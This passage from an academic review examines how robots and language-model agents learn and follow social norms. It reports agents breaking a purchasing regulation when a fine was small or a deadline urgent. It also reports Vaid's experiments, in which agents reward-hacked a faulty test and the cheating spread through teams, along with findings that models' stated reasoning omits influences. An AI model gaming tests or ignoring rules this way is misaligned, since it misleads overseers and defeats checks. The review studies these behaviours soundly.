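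In a simulation with 20 blocks and three owners, the robot learned rules that predicted what it was allowed to do with 99.5 per cent accuracy when it knew every owner and every permission. Accuracy was 76 per cent when it knew only a quarter of the permissions and had a rough idea of who owned what. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58 per cent. When the task was to throw away every block that the rules permitted, the robot that had learned rules made about six mistakes, compared with 15 for the robot with no rules.

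Tan and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot called Baxter. One user, Xuan, stopped it from throwing away a block by saying that the block belonged to Xuan. A second user, Jake, then told Baxter to throw away a block that it had classified as Xuan's, and it refused. Jake said that the block was his alone, and Baxter threw it away. The robot had learned a rule about property, but it relied on each speaker's claims about who owned what. It had no information about whether anyone else respected property or expected others to, so it in effect treated the speaker as the whole community.

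In 2020, Malle and colleagues proposed a method in which many people teach a robot norms. The designers first survey a community to build a starting set of norms. The robot then plays a *norm-learning game*, in text or virtual reality, with people from the place where it will work. A teacher might tell a nursing robot that it is at the front desk and must take Ms Jones her medication. The robot proposes a series of steps, and the teacher corrects it if it has mistaken the context, missed a norm or got the strength of a norm wrong. For example, if it plans to walk through an open door before announcing itself, the teacher can say that the announcement matters more. Mistakes in the game have no real consequences, so the robot can break rules there that it would never see anyone break on a well-run ward.

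They also suggest treating efficiency as another norm, with a mild force of perhaps 0.3, so that the robot can weigh saving time against being polite on a single scale. They say a full test of the model is still to come.

The five-part format includes prevalence, but the game provides little information about it. Teachers correct contexts, missing norms and strength, but their corrections don't cover how many people obey. The surveys measure only agreement. If every nurse on a ward agreed that staff must wash their hands but a third of them forgot, the robot would record nearly perfect compliance unless it also observed handwashing.

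### From what people say to what a robot should do

*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025), a doctoral dissertation in computer science, distinguishes knowing that a community holds a norm from adopting it, which the other models do not. The theory has three stages. The first works out which norms a person believes in from what that person says and resolves contradictions, such as when a library user says that nobody should eat there and later that snacks are fine. The second combines many people's statements to estimate what the population believes, allowing for ambiguous wording and unreliable speakers. Like Sarathy and colleagues, Olson uses Dempster-Shafer theory for this, but the evidence consists of what people say about right and wrong, so seeing somebody eat a sandwich doesn't count as support for the view that eating is acceptable.

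In the third stage, a moral reasoner decides which of these norms the system should adopt. In the segregated town, such a system could accurately record that most residents believe in separate reading rooms and still decline to enforce them. Its decision would depend on the principles behind the moral reasoner. Olson defines morality as objective norms that may conflict with those of a particular society. Malle and colleagues' definition does not require this philosophical commitment, but a robot that treats whatever its neighbours believe as binding makes a more dangerous one.

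The population's beliefs in Olson's second stage are close to the expectation belief, but people can think an action is wrong without demanding that others avoid it. Statements about right and wrong also do not cover compliance.

In the table, a model stores an item separately if a designer could read and change that item's value without altering the others. Only the 2020 format stores the instruction and each of the two beliefs separately.

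| Model | Instruction | Compliance belief | Expectation belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2019 interval | Yes | No, the width of the interval also expresses uncertainty | Yes, as a value from 0 to 1 |
| Malle and colleagues, 2020 format | Yes | Yes, as prevalence | Yes, as a value from −1 to +1 |
| Sarathy and colleagues | Yes | No, merged into endorsement | No, merged into endorsement |
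| Tan and Ong | Yes, named in advance | No | No, disapproval is only evidence that the norm exists |
| Oldenburg and Tan | Yes | Yes, as the probability that compliance is high enough | No |
| Köster and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Olson | Yes | No | Partly, as what the population believes one should do |

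## Experiments on language-model agents

A designer who used Malle and colleagues' 2020 format could look up a robot's estimate of how common a norm is. A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, has no labelled entry for any norm among its billions of numbers. Neither does an agent built on such a model, which can also run code, send messages or place orders. So researchers mostly have to change what the agent reads and observe what it does. They can then test whether it represents an instruction, whether it tracks what others do, and whether it tracks what others demand.

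### A rule in the system prompt

The instruction is the easiest of the three to supply. Developers write it into the *system prompt*, the text that a model receives before a user's request. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models on one such rule in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* Each model played Penny, a company's purchasing assistant, and had to choose a toner cartridge supplier. Penny's prompt stressed cost and delivery times but also mentioned a state regulation that purchases above $1,000 must go to suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered in two.

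When the prompt worded the regulation as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. Mentioning a small fine made several of them comply less. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent and Gemma 4's from 100 to 48, while GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 stayed at 100. If the chance of a $2,400 fine is one in ten, the fine costs the company $240 on average, far less than the $2,400 it saves by ignoring the rule. Some models seem to have treated the fine as a price, as parents did in a well-known study of a day-care centre that began fining them for late pick-ups.

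Models that broke the rule had usually noticed it, since their stated reasoning mentioned it in 96 per cent of 6,743 violations. That isn't enough to show that they treated the rule as a directive, because the sociologist who studies a library can also mention its rules without treating them as directives. Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 complied far less when the rule's verb was changed from "expects" to "recommends", so they were sensitive to the kind of difference in strength that Malle's participants found between such words.

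A rule in a system prompt does not give a model either of the two beliefs about a community. Penny's prompt, for example, did not mention whether other companies obeyed the regulation or insisted that others obey it. A developer's specification of how its models should behave has the same gap, because it records only that one company's demands. A model may instead get the beliefs from its training text, which includes a great deal about laws and may lead it to assume that most firms obey them and that the public wants them to.

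Developers will often prefer a rule that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about others. A company that forbids its agents to break into other computers wants them to obey even if every other agent is breaking in. In the change-of-belief test, such an agent should behave like the café customer with a fixed goal of orderliness. But for queuing or greeting people, the company would want an agent that notices when the custom has changed.

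Okamoto and colleagues ran part of that test by telling the models what had happened to a peer company. News that the peer had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent and Gemini's from 12 to 80. A fined company has broken the rule, so a model that tracked only how many companies comply should have complied less. The models responded to the enforcement instead. They may have taken the fine as a sign of what others demand, or they may only have expected breaking the rule to cost more. News that a peer had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, which was reliable in only two models.

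The models broke the rule most often when the employee mentioned an urgent deadline, which had nothing to do with other companies. When the prompt also worded the regulation neutrally and set a small fine, no model complied with the regulation more than 9 per cent of the time.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

Models are much better at predicting what people approve of than at following a rule under pressure. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to create 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models had to estimate the average American rating for every scenario.

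| Model | Average error, in points | People whose own ratings were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison favors the models more than it appears to, because the people weren't estimating an average. Suppose four people rate singing on a bus 1, 3, 5 and 7. The average is 4, and their ratings miss it by two points on average, even if all four know exactly what most people think. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, not a personal taste. That is partly right, but paying people to match the most common answer, as Krupka and Weber did, would make the comparison fairer.

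The models also shared some mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and two of the other three models also underestimated the rating. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns and prayers, while the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service.

Appropriateness ratings are closer to normative demand at the bottom of the scale than at the top. People who find shouting in church extremely inappropriate probably insist that others not do it, but nobody insists that others drink water in a park. Like Krupka and Weber's ratings, these also do not measure compliance.

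Language models' knowledge of one country's norms doesn't carry over well to others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), a successor study, compared estimates from GPT-5 and three newer models with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies found a behaviour more acceptable. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey ratings at 0.23 to 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking.

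When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest to those they gave for the United States in three of four cases, and second closest in the fourth. An agent in Algiers could therefore hold a well-informed expectation belief about the wrong community. Prompts in local languages helped only a little.

Models also exaggerate how people react to violations. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 Americans how observers would and should respond to 450 everyday violations, such as wearing a brother's underwear. When the observer was a stranger to the offender, the most common answer was to do nothing (60 per cent). Six models predicted too much gossip and confrontation. They were also worse at predicting what observers should do than what they would do, at least when the observer knew the offender.

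Rai and colleagues conclude that models learn regular behaviour more easily than the expectations behind it. This may be true, though some scenarios had only three human raters, too few to set a reliable standard for the models to match. There is better evidence that models exaggerate people's objections, much as the Saudi husbands overestimated other men's opposition to wives working. An agent that makes this mistake will follow some norms that nobody cares about, and may advise its users to do the same.

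People may demand different behavior from an AI agent than from each other. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated how appropriate different divisions of money in a dictator game were when made by a person or by a language model. They considered the same division most appropriate in both cases, but generally gave lower ratings when the model made the division. Text about how people should treat each other won't fully prepare a model for this difference.

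### When a teammate cheats

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents are influenced by what others do, which is different from predicting a norm from a description. The study comprised 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code contained a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified.

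Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where a program marked each submission accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The rate rose to 44 per cent among lone agents who read that sentence and fell to 6 per cent among team agents who had an empty record but not the sentence.

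Ninety-four per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 per cent in gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat marked as accepted than the same cheat marked as rejected, but most copied it even when it was marked as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record, 34 per cent cheated.

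The cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

### Conduct, permission or method?

Vaid made single changes to what the agents saw, and the results suggest that their behavior was more complicated than responding to what their teammates did and ignoring what anyone expected. All figures are for gpt-5.6-luna, and each row compares two conditions of one experiment.

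| Change | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line states that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| The labels disappear from the record | 96% | 88% |
| The sentence explaining acceptance disappears | 96% | 81% |
| The accepted cheat is a teammate's and not the agent's own earlier attempt | 86% | 100% |
| The cheater recommends the method in the team chat | 64% | 63% |
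| An honest teammate warns the others in the chat | 64% | 21% |
| Six honest teammates appear in the record, all of whom failed the test | 0% | 14% |

The fourth row is the hardest to explain by teammates' conduct. When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, there was no teammate to imitate, and 86 per cent of agents still cheated. A teammate's example added 14 percentage points, a real effect but a small part of the total. The last row is also hard to explain by conduct, because agents who saw six teammates obey the rule and fail were more likely to break it than agents who saw nobody. Honest conduct should strengthen the compliance belief, but it also showed these agents that honest attempts didn't pass the test.

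Vaid considers two explanations, permission and method. The permission explanation is that an accepted cheat shows agents what the system allows, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The method explanation is that the record contains working code for a test that every honest solution fails. This accounts better for the rejected cheats, because agents could run the visible tests themselves and see that the "rejected" approach passed.

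A rejection is also a weak sign of what the community demands, because in most of these experiments a program assigned the label and no teammate expressed a view. The warning in the chat was much closer to a demand, since an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule against cheating on it. The warning cut cheating by two thirds when the record had no labels. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the same warning.

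Even the warning doesn't isolate the effect of the expectation belief, because it also contained information about the test. For gpt-4.1, a note in the record that the test was faulty cut cheating from 86 to 44 per cent, even though nobody demanded anything.

If the agents believed that their team cheats and doesn't mind, they should have carried that belief to the next problem. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen cheating accepted cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Most of what the agents had learned therefore didn't persist as knowledge about a community.

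The experiments show that an agent's compliance with a written rule can fall sharply after it reads about one accepted violation, but not that teammates' conduct influences agents more than teammates' expectations do. To test this, a researcher could tell agents how many teammates cheat on such problems, without showing them any code, and separately tell them how many teammates condemn cheating.

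### A convention that nobody demands

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested agents without giving them a rule to follow or break. In each round of a naming game with 24 agents, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had access only to its own last five rounds and wasn't told it belonged to a population.

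With each of the four models tested, all the agents ended up using the same letter, and with three of the models they did so within 15 rounds of play across the population. Larger populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter. The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won more often than chance would explain. With only Q and M to choose from, agents based on Llama 3.1 had no significant preference at first, picking M 51 per cent of the time. By their third interaction, they picked it 56 per cent of the time, and M usually won.

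An agent in this game needs something like a compliance belief and nothing else. If p is the share of agents who it thinks use Q, then

expected points from choosing Q = 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

With two letters and p at 80 per cent, choosing Q earns 70 points on average and choosing M loses 20. This gives the agent a reason to choose Q, but no reason to mind if two other agents choose M. If its own partner picks a different letter, both lose the same number of points, so the loss isn't a punishment. Under the three conditions, the choice of letter is therefore a shared habit, and it would count as a norm only if "expect" meant "predict".

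Anagnou and Salge do count the letter as a norm, though a weak case of one, because agents affect one another's scores and different runs end with different letters. They report a follow-up by Flint and colleagues in which larger populations settled on the same word more often across runs, and above a certain size they always did. Oddly, the word then stops being a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition, although each agent still sees five past rounds and tries to match its partner. Under the three-condition definition, the word's status is the same below and above that size, because it depends on what the agents have in mind.

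The habit was easy to overturn in some models. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, and the share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. An agent with only five rounds of evidence about others can change its mind quickly. A convention might last longer if people also demanded that others follow it, since the first to switch would face complaints.

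Researchers can give agents a way to object. Anagnou and Salge describe a game by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could spend resources to punish players who gave too little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and did somewhat better as a result, while Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that its populations lost resources. Vallinder and Hughes had told the agents to maximise their own resources, so the punishment may have been a tactic rather than a demand.

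### Changing who can see the vote

Bito, Nishimoto et al. (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, came closer to separating the two beliefs. They asked six models to vote on whether a meeting room should display a banana or an apple. Each model had a stated preference, and the colleagues it had consulted all preferred the other fruit. The researchers then changed one sentence of the prompt at a time to vary whether the ballot was secret or named, whether the vote counted in a performance review, and whether the colleagues were temporary or permanent. In a comparison condition, the colleagues had better information because they had studied the room's colours and lighting.

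Four of the six models gave in to their colleagues more often when the ballot was named. Five did when the named ballot also counted in a performance review. The colleagues' opinions did not change, so these models were responding to how others might react. Like the café customer who queues only to avoid complaints, GPT-5.1 responded strongly to the review but barely to the named ballot.

This is good evidence that the prospect of being judged can change a model's behavior when the opinions of others stay fixed. It isn't quite evidence of an expectation belief, since a colleague who likes bananas doesn't necessarily demand that everyone vote for them. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of others' conduct, because the colleagues had stated a preference but hadn't yet voted.

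None of these studies varies believed compliance and believed demand independently, as the four car-park signs would. The experiment would be cheap to run on agents. Penny's prompt could state that either 90 or 20 per cent of similar companies buy from certified suppliers, and that either 90 or 20 per cent insist that others do, with the rule, prices and fine unchanged. A strict norm-follower would comply only when both figures were high.

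### Completing the pattern

A language model might behave appropriately without either belief. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues propose that people usually act by completing a pattern. A woman entering a library recognises what kind of place it is and what kind of person she is there, and does what such a person does in such a place. She doesn't have to estimate how many readers are quiet or how many insist on quiet. Language models are a natural comparison because they learn by predicting how a text continues.

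The theory offers a simple explanation for much of what Vaid found. If a record contains an accepted cheat, another cheat is a likely next entry, and it matters little whether a teammate or the agent wrote the first one. The theory also fits the finding that three-year-olds enforced the rules of "daxing" after watching one adult.

It has more trouble when the examples conflict with the facts. Suppose an agent reads ten entries in which teammates report a faulty test, followed by a sentence stating that all ten have since started cheating and that nobody minds. The agent will report the test if it continues the most common pattern, but if it keeps track of conduct and demand, it will notice that both have changed. Vaid's audit line was a small experiment of this kind, since the cheat stayed in the record and only one sentence changed its meaning. That sentence reduced cheating from 96 to 68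 per cent, but most agents still followed the example.

Leibo and colleagues could answer that the sentence is also part of the context, and that a good enough system would complete the whole pattern correctly. That must be true, but the system would have to extract from the text how many others comply and whether they object, and then act on that information, which is the information the two beliefs contain. The theory and the definition are then compatible, because the theory describes how an agent gets from a situation to an action and the definition describes what the action depends on.

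The theory's flexibility is also a weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same kind of record as gpt-5.6-luna and did the opposite. We can say that it completed a different pattern because it is a different kind of agent, but that explanation would fit anything it did. The two beliefs at least lead to a prediction that the change-of-belief test could disprove.

### What behaviour can show

If an agent keeps obeying a rule whatever it reads about others, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, its obedience doesn't depend on beliefs about them, though it may still have such beliefs. If its behavior changes, the new text caused the change, but a sentence such as "most teams do this" may work as information, as permission or as a hint about what the user wants. Control conditions can rule out these explanations one at a time. For example, a sentence about how many people in an unrelated company comply should have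 little effect on an agent that is tracking its own community.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it, so Vaid gives more weight to the experiments with labels than to what the agents wrote. Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may also apologise for a violation and promise to change, but then behave as before.

Examining a model's internal activity can help, though the results so far are modest. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads this activity, to recognise when Llama 3.1 8B had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35, with overlapping margins of error. The probe detects permission rather than a belief about how many teammates cheat. Bito and colleagues found that a named ballot and better-informed colleagues shifted a larger Llama model's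 internal activity in different directions. But the two prompts also contained different sentences, which alone would produce some difference.

A stronger test would present the same fact in several forms. For example, a sentence, a table or a log of a hundred submissions could show an agent that only 20 per cent of its teammates follow a rule. If the agent has a compliance belief, each form should change its behaviour by a similar amount, and should also change its answer when a newcomer asks what people here usually do. An agent that responds to the log but not to the sentence is probably imitating examples. We would accept much the same evidence of a belief from a person, but we can also assume that a person will still hold the belief tomorrow. An agent that reads the fact only in its prompt loses it when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it.
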